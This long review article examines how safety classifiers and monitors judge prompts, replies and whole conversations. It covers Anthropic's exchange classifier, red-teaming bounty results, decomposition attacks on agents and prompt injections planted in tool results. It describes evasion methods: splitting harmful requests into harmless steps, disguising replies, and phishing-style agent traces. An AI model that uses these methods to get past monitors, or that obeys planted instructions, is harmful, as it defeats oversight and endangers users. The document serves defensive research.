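Defining harm as compliance with a malicious intent limits the result further. The camper has no such intent, so "Sure, good idea" would count as safe. The reverse case was far more common. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe.

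The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many harmful responses followed a benign prompt. Of the 6,000 prompts, 2,822 were labeled benign. Given the 1,535 harmful responses and the rate at which the two labels agreed, only about 35 to 60 harmful responses can have followed benign prompts. That is at most 4% of the harmful responses and about 0.1% of all pairs. Some of those responses were probably harmful by themselves. The dataset therefore contains very little pair-dependent harm.

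The researchers also tested how much of a response a classifier has to read by cutting each response off at different points. The first 30% was enough to reach about 85–95% of the AUPRC for the full text. For four of the five classifiers, most of the gain came in the first 10%. Llama Guard reached about 0.78 after 30%.

This makes sense if harm means compliance, because models often refuse or agree in the first few words, as in "I can't help with that" or "Sure! Here is how." A monitor that could stop a response at that point would spare the user most of the harmful text and save the company the cost of generating it. The researchers did not run such a system from start to finish, so they could not say how many good responses it would interrupt. They also warn that an attacker could make the harmful part come late.

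A monitor may not be able to detect pair-dependent harm so early. In the recipe for the user with a peanut allergy, the danger appears only where the recipe mentions peanut butter, so a monitor could not detect it from a friendly opening. But in "Yes, that's fine," the first word is enough for a monitor that has also seen the question about warfarin. The 30% figure is therefore a result about detecting compliance, and it would need a separate test on exchanges like these.

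### Conversations compared with single requests

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared guard models' performance on single requests or statements with their performance on conversations in which the user's intent emerges gradually. The comparison covered computer code and cybersecurity, and excluded five of the 19 models because they barely worked. Of the other 14, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations than on single inputs for code, and 13 did for cybersecurity. The average improvement was more than 5%.

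Kang and colleagues attribute the better results on conversations to the additional context. That may be right, but the conversations were different texts rather than the single requests with context added. They were longer and included a model's replies, which may have stated the harm more openly. A guard model that judged only the worst sentence could therefore also have done better on them. Separating these explanations would require pairs of conversations with the same final message but different earlier messages.

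Classifiers do not always use the extra text they are given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models short explanations of unfamiliar terms in the prompts they were judging. The explanations raised F1, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.06 for slang and events too recent to be in the models' training data. They made no consistent difference for regional terms in four other languages, probably because most of the models had already learned those terms. The models were also unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the safety rules conflicted with what they had learned in training.

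Explaining a word is a different task from matching a reply to its prompt, so the 0.06 doesn't apply here. But the resistance to new information could matter for pairwise monitoring. A classifier that has learned to treat "Sure, good idea" as harmless has to change that judgment when the prompt makes the reply harmful. A classifier trained on complete exchanges for this purpose, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, might do so more readily than a general model.

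### Supportive replies to users at risk

Companion apps offer the clearest recent examples of replies that are kind in one exchange and dangerous in another. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika, an app that acts as a friend or romantic partner. They had a language model play nine invented users, including some with depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and collected 1,674 pairs of messages. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful in light of the message before it.

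The judge labelled 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. Replika supported the user or mirrored what the user had just said in 90.9% of its replies, but how often its support was harmful varied with the user's message. When the invented user expressed an intention to do something risky, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. When the user expressed a harmful belief, 13.8% were. Harm was rarest after neutral or constructive messages.

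A user with post-traumatic stress told Replika about drinking every night to cope with flashbacks. Replika answered, "I'll support you and help you keep this going." The same sentence would be good encouragement for someone who had started running or stopped drinking. A monitor that scored only Replika's messages would have had little basis for flagging the reply.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.ai, another companion app, where the judge labelled 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful. Harm was again most frequent when the app supported a user who expressed something risky.

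These rates come from scripts designed to bring up dangerous subjects, so they don't represent what ordinary users experience. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. For Replika, it matched 86.8% of 250 labels that the researchers assigned by hand, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a judge that labeled every reply harmless would have matched about 85%. Agreement on the harmful replies alone would have been more informative.

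There was also no comparison with replies judged alone, so it is unknown how many harmful replies a per-message monitor would have missed. Many of the users' messages were alarming enough for a prompt classifier to flag. But flagging them would not settle how to respond, because a user who admits to drinking every night needs a good reply more than a blocked one.

### How often it happens in real traffic

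None of these results gives the rate of pair-dependent harm in ordinary conversations with AI systems. The figure of about 5% covers changes in either direction, and it comes from judgements of rudeness in comments that people wrote to each other. Sun and colleagues found context-sensitive harm so rare on Reddit that they searched for it by keyword and skipped forums with a friendly reputation. Mishra and colleagues used a definition that excludes most pair-dependent harm, and Juneja and Lomidze wrote scenarios to provoke it.

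The rate could be lower or higher in AI chats than in online comments. Chat models often repeat the question in their answers, which makes the harm visible in the reply alone. But people ask them about medicines, money and personal crises, where a short answer can do more damage than a rude comment.

Measuring how often harm exists only in the pairing would require a random sample of real exchanges, with separate groups of people judging the prompt alone, the response alone and the two together. The sample would have to be very large, because if one exchange in 10,000 were a true case, a sample of 10,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none. Annotator errors would be an even bigger problem. At that rate, annotators who wrongly marked just 1% of the harmless exchanges would produce about 100 false cases for each real one, and given the levels of agreement found so far, their error rate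 would probably be higher than 1%.

Researchers could get more examples for training and testing by looking for likely cases first, as Xenos and colleagues did when they more than doubled the share of context-sensitive comments in their sample. To estimate the rate of such cases, they would also have to check a random sample of the exchanges that the search did not select.

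## How does a classifier that reads prompt and response together work?

A pairwise monitor scores the prompt and response together, so it can flag "yes" after one of the two insulin questions and pass it after the other. Some downloadable guard models already work this way. The main evidence on whether the design stops determined attackers comes from Anthropic, which had people attack both a system with two separate classifiers and its replacement, a single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

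### What current tools receive

Developers can send text directly to OpenAI's moderation service or request moderation scores along with a reply from an OpenAI model. Direct requests can contain a string, a list of strings, or a mix of text and images, but none of these formats marks one text as the question and another as its answer. When developers request scores with a reply, the service returns one result for the input and another for the output. OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether the output score takes the input into account.

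A developer could score the prompt and reply together by pasting them into one string, but a flag wouldn't show which of them caused it. Sun and colleagues ran into this problem with Perspective. OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024. Apart from OpenAI's own test set, the evaluations in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) use tweets, forum posts and online comments rather than conversations with chatbots.

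Llama Guard 4, the latest version of Meta's guard model, receives both the user's message and the reply when it scores the reply. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to include the user's message because it gives important context, and to leave the reply out when they check the user's message. The template has room for several exchanges and contains an instruction to assess only the last message.

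Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, follows the same pattern. In Qwen's sample code, the model receives only the prompt when checking a prompt, and both the prompt and the reply when checking a reply. It labels the text safe, unsafe or controversial and names the kind of harm. For replies, it also reports whether the reply was a refusal.

Giving a classifier the prompt doesn't help if its policy doesn't cover the harm. OpenAI's 13 categories cover subjects such as violence, hate and self-harm, but not dangerous medical advice. A classifier that applied them perfectly would pass "Yes, that's fine" even if it had also read the warfarin patient's question. Llama Guard's default list does include medical advice, but it forbids all specialised advice, good or bad. A classifier that followed it literally would also flag a correct warning not to combine the two drugs.

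Qwen3Guard's self-harm category fits the camper's case better, since it includes encouraging "dangerous activities that could lead to serious injury or death." Developers can also write their own categories for Llama Guard. Only a test could show how reliably either model would apply such a rule to a three-word reply.

Qwen3Guard's streaming version checks a reply while the chat model is still writing it. It scores the prompt first and then each token (a word or part of a word) as it arrives. It flags the reply only after two problem tokens in a row, so one stray score has no effect. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version scored about two F1 points lower than the version that waits for the full text. Annotators also marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies, and the streaming version raised its first flag within that sentence about 86% of the time.

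To train the streaming version, the Qwen team had to find where the harm began in each harmful reply. They had several language models continue the reply from each token. They then looked for the first point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also rated the text up to that point as unsafe.

The formula in the report gives the judge only the beginning of the reply, without the prompt. If the team ran it that way, the judge would have had no basis for marking "Sure, good idea" as unsafe. The streaming version would then have learned little about harm that depends on the pairing of prompt and reply, even though it receives the prompt.

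### Two classifiers with half the evidence each

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system for stopping people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system used two classifiers, trained on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what isn't. One classifier read the prompt, and the other read only the reply. At each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and the system cut the reply off if the estimate rose above a threshold.

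The researchers knew that some replies would make sense only to someone who had the prompt, so they trained the prompt classifier to block any attempt to set up a code or otherwise make the reply unreadable without the prompt. A monitor that recognises such an attempt can judge the prompt alone, because it doesn't have to decode the reply.

The prompt classifier accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers in that system. On a random sample of prompts from the researchers' red-teaming programme, a model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. Adding the prompt classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

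Cunningham and colleagues later found two general ways around this design. An attacker could split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless, so the prompt classifier didn't block it, or get the model to disguise its reply, so the reply classifier didn't block that either. When an attacker used both methods, each classifier received text that looked harmless, but the model still had all the information it needed to interpret and answer the request.

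These methods also make the model less useful to the attacker. The researchers tried two of them on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers thought attackers could probably find methods that reduced accuracy less. Neither method used a disguise that can only be understood with the prompt, so the results don't show how much accuracy the model would lose with one that does.

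### The exchange classifier, step by step

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a replacement for both classifiers, the exchange classifier. It works as follows:

1. The user sends a prompt, and the classifier scores it before the model has written anything.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the model starts its reply. As each batch of tokens arrives, the classifier scores the exchange again, with the earlier conversation, the prompt and the reply so far in view.
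3. If any of these scores crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply. Otherwise the reply runs to its end.

Let *c* be the earlier conversation, *p* the prompt and *r*ₖ the reply up to batch *k*. The older system blocks an exchange if

*f*(*c*, *p*) > *t*₁ or *g*(*r*ₖ) > *t*₂,

where *f* is the prompt classifier, *g* the reply classifier, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ their thresholds. This is the either-score rule. The exchange classifier blocks if

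*f*(*c*, *p*, *r*ₖ) > *t*

at any point, starting with *k* = 0, when there is no reply yet. The score for a reply can now change with the question. Rereading a long conversation for every batch would be slow, so the system stores the computation it has already done on the earlier text.

Scoring an unfinished reply makes sense because harm often shows early, as Mishra and colleagues found when they cut responses short. But the system still has to stop the reply before it reveals anything important. Sharma and colleagues checked this for the 2025 system with about 10,000 attempted attacks. In 117 of them, the reply classifier flagged the reply only after harmful text had already appeared.

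Software errors can add to the delay. During the 2025 red-teaming, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and for a while this made one attack look like a complete success.

Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier by giving their existing prompt classifier the reply as well as the prompt. This worked even though they hadn't trained it specifically to judge exchanges. The 2025 training data may have prepared it for this. That data included attacks spread over several turns, so the classifier had probably already been trained on text in which a model's reply followed a user's message.

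The researchers also noticed that when a model answers a divided request, it often reassembles the parts in a way that resembles the codes the prompt classifier had learned to block. The exchange classifier may therefore often detect that someone is hiding something without interpreting the prompt and reply together, which could be enough to stop many attackers.

It would not help the warfarin patient, who isn't hiding anything. A classifier for medical advice would need a policy that covers bad advice, and probably training examples in which an ordinary question and an ordinary answer are dangerous together.

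### The red-teaming comparison

To compare the two systems, Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to find a single method that would get the protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bounties grew with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

A language model graded each answer against a list of key details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half of that model's score. A jailbreak that worked on at least six of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that worked on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

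| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find a universal jailbreak | 27 hours (average) | 100 hours |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The query counts leave out people whose queries the classifiers rarely refused, since they may have been using the free access for something else.

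Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities 2.1 times as often per query in the older system. Anthropic's summary describes this as cutting successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. But the figure counts successful methods per query sent, so it measures how hard it was to find a working method, and a single method could succeed many times once found.

The exchange classifier also refused fewer queries from ordinary users, 38 in 100,000 compared with 73. So if it really was harder to beat, that wasn't because it blocked more of everything. These rates come from each system's first week in production. The two systems may have handled different traffic, and some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, but a week of traffic is probably large enough that chance explains little of the difference.

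### Could the difference be chance?

The vulnerability counts are much smaller, and chance could easily explain the gap between them. Red-teamers found 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries, and 24.5% of those queries went to the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally hard to beat, about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities would be expected in the exchange classifier. The red-teamers found two. With equally strong systems, the probability of finding two or fewer is

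*P*(*X* ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25,

where the sum runs over *k* = 0, 1 and 2, and C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 15 vulnerabilities. In other words, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four even if it were no better. Two more discoveries would have made the rates nearly equal. A 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's true rate runs from about a twentieth of the older system's rate to about twice that rate.

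More testing would have helped only somewhat. If red-teamers had sent 695,000 queries to each system and kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rates, they would have found about six in the exchange classifier and 13 in the older system. A gap that large would still occur about one time in 12 if the two systems were equally vulnerable.

These calculations assume that each query is an independent attempt, but a red-teamer who is making progress will send many variations on one idea, and one talented person may find several vulnerabilities. This clustering makes large gaps more likely by chance, so the true figure is probably higher than one in four.

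The difference in effort could also bias the comparison. If red-teamers find the easy methods first, discoveries slow down over time, which favours the older system because it received three times as many queries. If they get better with practice, the bias favours the newer system.

The difference between 27 and 100 hours is even weaker evidence, because the 100 hours come from a single jailbreak and the red-teamers reported their own times. Anthropic's later systems also used exchange classifiers and had discovery rates at least as low, but high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find in the first system, and the only one found in the second took 30. None of these later vulnerabilities was universal, so the times aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that 100 hours was unusually long.

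### What else changed between the two systems

The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected the newer Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models mattered much, because the earlier work had shown that a system's resistance to attacks depends mainly on its classifiers. The 2025 figures support this view. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate of successful attacks only from about 16% to 14%, while adding the classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

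A more capable model might still make the exchange classifier's task harder, because it could follow a complicated disguise while losing less detail. Better safety training might make the task easier, because the model might refuse more attacks itself. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that the classifiers differed in size. The older system used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to classify prompts but a smaller model to classify replies. The exchange classifier was also a version of Haiku 3.5, so the switch gave replies a larger classifier as well as adding the prompt. It also increased compute by 50%.

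Sharma and colleagues had already trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. A Haiku-sized classifier that read only replies might therefore have achieved some or all of the improvement, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report testing one.

### Reasons to credit the design

The count of vulnerabilities is only part of the case for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues designed it in response to weaknesses they had already observed, and it should help because it can score identical replies differently when the prompts differ, which a reply-only classifier of any size can't do.

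Results from later systems support the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which an exchange classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a better one. They then built a version that uses an activation probe for the first stage. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade and one in 198,000 queries to the final system.

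The three newer systems, which score whole exchanges, had a total of eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally hard to beat and the queries were independent, a gap this large in favour of the newer systems would occur by chance about one time in 22.

That is better evidence that the newer systems are harder to beat than it is of why, because the later versions also used newer classifier models and the rules of the test changed. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions, changed the bounties to reward universal jailbreaks more, and gave red-teamers practice questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes should have made attacks easier to find, so the lower rates are encouraging. But outside the bounty programme, expert red-teamers using automated tools found universal jailbreaks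 for the cascade after substantial effort.

The researchers also don't report how many of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older system produced replies that a classifier could recognise as harmful only with the prompt. If most used disguises recognisable from the reply alone, a better reply classifier could have stopped them, and the improvement would have little to do with pair-dependent harm. The exchange classifier also read the earlier conversation, so some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from pairing each reply with its own prompt.

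## What do monitors that read the whole conversation catch?

When a user splits a harmful task into ordinary-looking steps, monitors that read the whole conversation catch it more often than monitors that read one message at a time. The improvement varies by test, and in the most detailed comparison the single-message monitor already caught most of these tasks. Nearly all the evidence concerns deliberate misuse, much of it through AI agents. We can learn little from it about accidental harm, such as when a user mentions warfarin early in a chat and later asks about a sore back.

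### How harm builds up over several turns

Suppose a man asks an assistant where a named woman works, then which gyms are near her office, then what time their evening classes end. Each question is ordinary, but together the answers would help him follow her home.

A conversation can also become harmful gradually, starting with a general subject and going slightly further with each request. The defence in *THRD* (2026) checks for signs that appear only across several turns, such as increasingly sensitive topics or earlier turns that progress towards harm.

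Sometimes a later message means little without an earlier one. "How much would be too much for her?" is a reasonable question about salt in a grandmother's soup, but a worrying one after a conversation about sedatives. CoSafe, a set of 1,400 prompts, covers messages that refer back in this way. However, Mishra and colleagues, who defined accumulated harm, found that differences in conversation length made it unsuitable for their main comparison of monitors.

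Chat models are also more likely to help with a harmful goal when it is spread over several turns. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) found that this raised GPT-5-mini's harm score from 0% to 14%, and the scores of two smaller models from 10% to 86% and from 1% to 42%.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless steps

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how little of a task's harm is left in each step when the task is split up. Their test set, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as stealing data, tampering with audit records and committing financial fraud. A language model split each task into three to nine steps, six on average, that were each meant to look harmless on their own.

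The researchers then gave each step, without the rest of its task, to three guard models. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the steps benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and IBM's Granite Guardian 97.0%. On a sample of 150 steps, human labels matched the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time.

Since the steps were harmless by themselves, a more accurate guard would also have let them through. The 3% that were flagged could still help a monitor somewhat. If each step of a six-step task independently had a 3% chance of being flagged, about one task in six would contain a flagged step. But a developer would also need to know how often the guards flag similar-looking steps in honest work.

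The agents themselves did little better. Six of the seven in the study refused 88% to 96% of the harmful tasks when given the whole task in one prompt, but only 6% to 17% when given it in steps. Those six fully completed at most 3% of the undivided tasks and 43% to 68% of the split ones. Split tasks usually failed because the agent couldn't operate the software.

Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation between steps to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each, so neither the guards nor the agents had any history to read. The results therefore show how much evidence is lost when each step is judged alone, but not how much a monitor would recover by reading the steps together.

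### Reading the requests in sequence

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor for this purpose in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe the design and tested their own version of it. It works as follows:

1. The user sends a request.
2. A small language model reads all the requests so far and returns a probability that they serve a harmful goal.
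3. If the probability crosses a threshold, the system stops the conversation. Otherwise it carries on, and the monitor reads the longer list after the next request.

The monitor needs a carefully written prompt but no special training. Chen and colleagues tried ten models as monitors. They found that a small model could beat models built for long reasoning, at a fraction of the cost, if its prompt included worked examples or asked it to reason step by step.

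Their scoring was generous about timing. A monitor got full credit for flagging any request up to and including the one that made the harmful goal achievable, even the very first.

Pramod and colleagues tried nine of the original prompts on a newer model, Gemma 4. On split tasks, the AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.96. The four prompts with worked examples did worst in practice because they gave 10% to 31% of the harmless tasks the highest possible score, and no threshold could separate those tasks from the harmful ones.

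Step-by-step reasoning was also not worth the extra text. With Gemma 4, it made the monitor write 49 to 80 times as much and raised AUC by only 0.01 to 0.04. With Qwen3.6, it made the monitor write 38 to 113 times as much and slightly lowered AUC.

What makes the design work is that the model reads the requests together. A system can cover the whole conversation without doing that. When Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, built their own version of a sequential monitor, they scored the turns and kept a running total:

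*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + *ℓ*ᵢ)

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is positive if turn *i* looks more like a harmful turn than a harmless one, and negative otherwise. The system stops the conversation when the total *G*ᵢ reaches a threshold. This rule detects a change quickly if harmful turns tend to raise the total. But like any sum of separate scores, the total can't reflect how ordinary-looking turns fit together. The monitor missed most of the successful jailbreaks in the test.

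A monitor can process turns separately and still avoid that problem. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that condenses each turn into a list of numbers, then uses a second network to compare the lists. Unlike a single danger score, a list can preserve what a turn was about. On 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 of 0.94. It beat Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative tested, by 0.07 and had half its false positive rate.

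The same approach can work for pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines hateful picture stories in which each image prompt looks innocuous. A monitor read the accumulated prompts before each new panel was generated, so it could stop the story at that point. It had high recall and very few false positives.

### The full history against one message

The most detailed comparison comes from Pramod and colleagues, who built a collection of about 6,200 traces. A trace is a complete record of the messages between a user, an agent and the agent's tools. For the split tasks, they took lists of requests from Chen and colleagues' data, typically seven per harmful task. They used Gemma 4 to write the agent's messages and make up the tools' results. They also made a second version of each harmful trace with unrelated, harmless requests mixed in.

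They tested 17 monitors in all. The three main ones used the same language model but differed in what it read and what it had to score:

- The current-message monitor read only the agent's latest message and scored how harmful the action in it was.
- The full-history monitor read everything so far, including the user's requests and the tools' results, and scored how malicious the tasks were when taken together.
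- The action monitor read the same history but scored only the agent's latest action.

Scores ran from 1 to 10. A trace was flagged if any of its scores reached the threshold, and the researchers considered only thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless traces.

With Gemma 4 as the monitor on split tasks, the current-message version had an AUC of 0.904 and a recall of 78.4%. Giving it the full history raised these to 0.960 and 95.6%. The current-message monitor therefore missed 21.6% of the harmful traces, almost five times the 4.4% that the full-history monitor missed. Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by only one to five percentage points.

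The result for the current-message monitor is also less stable. Pramod and colleagues repeatedly resampled their traces, and in 12% of the samples no threshold kept the monitor's false positive rate at or below 10%.

All nine models that ran both versions did better with the full history, with gains in AUC of 0.03 to 0.09. On the tasks without added requests, even the smallest monitor, a version of Qwen3.5 with two billion parameters, did better with the full history (an AUC of 0.941) than any model did with single messages. The best of those was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at 0.935.

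A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for most products, though. If one task in 1,000 were harmful and a monitor had that false positive rate and 95.6% recall, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues also considered a limit of 2%. With Gemma 4, no threshold met that limit in five of the six combinations of three main monitors and two kinds of attack. The comparison shows which evidence helps a monitor, but these monitors aren't ready to stop agents automatically.

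### Why one message was often enough

A recall of 78.4% seems surprisingly high for a monitor that reads one message at a time, since the attack is meant to hide the harm from such a monitor. Recall was high mainly because the agent's actions were often harmful on their own, even though each of the user's requests was harmless.

In one trace, the user asks the agent to draft an email posing as a company's IT department. In later requests, the user has the agent send it to employees, save the passwords that come back, log in to the company's portal and email financial data to an outsider. The harmful goal is the data theft at the end, but a message in which an agent saves other people's passwords to a file looks suspicious even without the conversation history.

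After setting aside 105 harmful traces, the researchers had 1,059 in which a language model had marked the agent's first concretely harmful action. In 636 of them, that action came before the step that achieved the final goal, and the median gap across all 1,059 was eight messages. The current-message monitor therefore had several chances to catch a harmful trace, and it needed only one flag to do so.

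The difference between requests and actions also helps explain why this result differs so much from DecompBench's. The guards in DecompBench read instructions that a language model had written to look harmless, and applied their usual standard for what is unsafe. Pramod and colleagues' monitor read what the agent did, and its threshold could be set low enough to flag one in ten harmless traces.

In the 105 traces they set aside, the language model that did the labelling had found no action that was concretely harmful in itself. Some of these traces may be the purest examples of cross-turn harm. They counted towards AUC but not recall, so the 78.4% recall covers only traces in which at least one action was harmful in itself.

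How the researchers made the traces may also have helped the monitors. They gave Gemma 4 the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's messages, because many requests were ambiguous without it. As a result, the agent sometimes pursued the goal before the user asked for it. A real agent that didn't know the goal might have acted less suspiciously.

To check for this, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 rewrite the agent's messages in 50 harmful traces without telling it the goal. The full-history monitor flagged 40 of the rewritten traces, compared with 42 of the originals. In 34 of those 40, the first flag fell on a user's message, which the rewrite had left unchanged. The result is reassuring about the full-history monitor but not about the current-message monitor, which wasn't tested and reads only the agent's messages.

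### When the flag arrives

Recall counts a flag anywhere in the trace, even if the agent has already sent the stolen data or hasn't yet done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues therefore defined a harm window, which runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action until it carries out the final goal.

Let *E* be the message in which the agent first commits to something concretely harmful, *X* the message that carries out the final goal, and *t*\* the first message whose score reaches the threshold. The monitor gets credit if

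*E* ≤ *t*\* ≤ *X*.

The trace with the fake IT email has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The agent drafts the email at message 14. The window runs from message 25, when the agent sets out to send the email, to message 68, when it mails the stolen data. A flag on the draft is early, and a flag at message 71 is too late to stop anything. Across the split tasks, the median window was ten messages long.

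The table gives results for split tasks with Gemma 4. Its last row describes a two-stage monitor, in which one call to the language model picks out suspicious quotations from the history and another scores them without reading the rest.

| Monitor | Recall | First flag in window | In window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Full history, overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.5% |
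| Full history, latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Quotations from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 35.9% |

The monitor with the highest recall was the worst at placing its first flag in the window. Almost all the misplaced flags came too early. When the researchers fixed the thresholds beforehand, at most 3% of first flags came too late.

Much of the full-history monitor's poor result comes from how the window is defined. The window always opens on a message from the agent, but this monitor also scores the user's messages, and it often flagged a request just before the agent acted on it. Such a flag comes too early to count, although a company might consider it ideal because nothing harmful has happened yet. When Pramod and colleagues counted only scores on the agent's messages, the share in the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the action monitor's 43.3%.

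Many of the other early flags were reasonable too. The researchers examined 21, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the fake email or searching for someone's login details, which their definition deliberately places before the window. Two fell on actions that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no good reason behind it.

The ranking changes in the last column of the table, where thresholds were set more realistically. For the column before it, the researchers chose each monitor's best threshold after scoring the test traces, which no one can do in a real product. For the last column, they set thresholds beforehand using a separate set of harmless traces, and averaged the results over 500 random choices of that set. On this fairer test, the action monitor fell behind the current-message monitor. In a single test of this kind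 with Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the action monitor stayed slightly ahead, at 39.5% to 36.4%. So there is good evidence that the full history helps a monitor find harmful traces, but much weaker evidence that it helps with timing.

The labels add some uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 marked the message where the harm began. A model from another company labelled 40 of the same traces and chose the same message in 27 of them.

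How much an early flag matters depends on what the system does next. Ending the conversation at the first suspicious request would interrupt some honest users. TrajSafe, a monitor designed by Guo and colleagues, has milder options. It follows the whole conversation and can tell the chat model to ask about the user's goal, leave out certain details, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. It is trained to stay silent when the user's goal is harmless and to step in only once or twice when the goal is harmful.

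### Instructions planted in tool results

The full-history monitor failed almost completely on prompt injections planted in the emails, web pages and other text an agent reads while working for its user. An agent that obeys one might send money to a stranger during an ordinary task. Pramod and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,828 such traces, and the figures below are again for Gemma 4.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall |
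|---|---:|---:|
| Current message | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Full history, overall intent | 0.521 | no usable threshold |
| Full history, latest action | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotations from the history | 0.990 | 99.5% |

Every trace contained a planted instruction. In the harmless traces, the agent ignored it and finished the user's task. The full-history monitor had to score whether the tasks in the conversation were malicious overall, and the planted instruction was malicious whether or not the agent followed it. The monitor gave the highest possible score to 63% of the harmless traces, so no threshold could keep false positives below 10%.

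As with the question about a neighbour's Wi-Fi, whether harm follows depends on what the model does with the alarming text. Having more text to read doesn't help a monitor that is instructed to score the wrong thing.

A monitor that never reads the agent's messages has a more basic problem, because the text it sees from the user and the tools is much the same whether the agent obeys or not. Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt, which uses only that text, had an AUC of 0.511. When Pramod and colleagues added the agent's messages and asked for a score of the agent's latest action, the AUC rose to 0.852. With Qwen3.6, the same change raised it from 0.617 to 0.987.

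The history helped once the monitor scored the right thing. The current-message monitor missed 18.5% of the attacks, while the action monitor missed 0.3%. This makes sense, because a payment looks ordinary unless one knows that the user never asked for it. But the benefit depended partly on the model. With the smallest Qwen3.5, the action monitor's recall was 46%, compared with 59% for the current-message monitor.

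Guard models also struggled, even with the full history. Llama Guard 4's AUC was 0.913 on split tasks (without the added requests) but 0.803 on planted instructions, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Each checks for a list of kinds of harmful content, and neither list includes an agent following an instruction that its user never gave.

### Conversations in which the model refused

A monitor that reads whole conversations also has to handle users who ask for something harmful and don't get it. Pramod and colleagues tested this with 548 harmful split-task traces. They made three copies of each trace and ended each copy by replacing the agent's next step with a refusal, one at the first harmful action, one at the final goal and one in between.

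The most informative copies are those in which the agent refuses at the first harmful action, because it never does anything harmful. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless traces, the current-message monitor flagged 28% of these copies, the action monitor 47% and the full-history monitor 95%.

The full-history monitor treated refusals as evidence and gave them an average score of 9.3 out of 10, probably because a message that declines to help with apparent fraud also states that the conversation looks like fraud. The other two monitors gave the refusals the lowest score. They raised their flags earlier, while the agent was still doing preparatory work.

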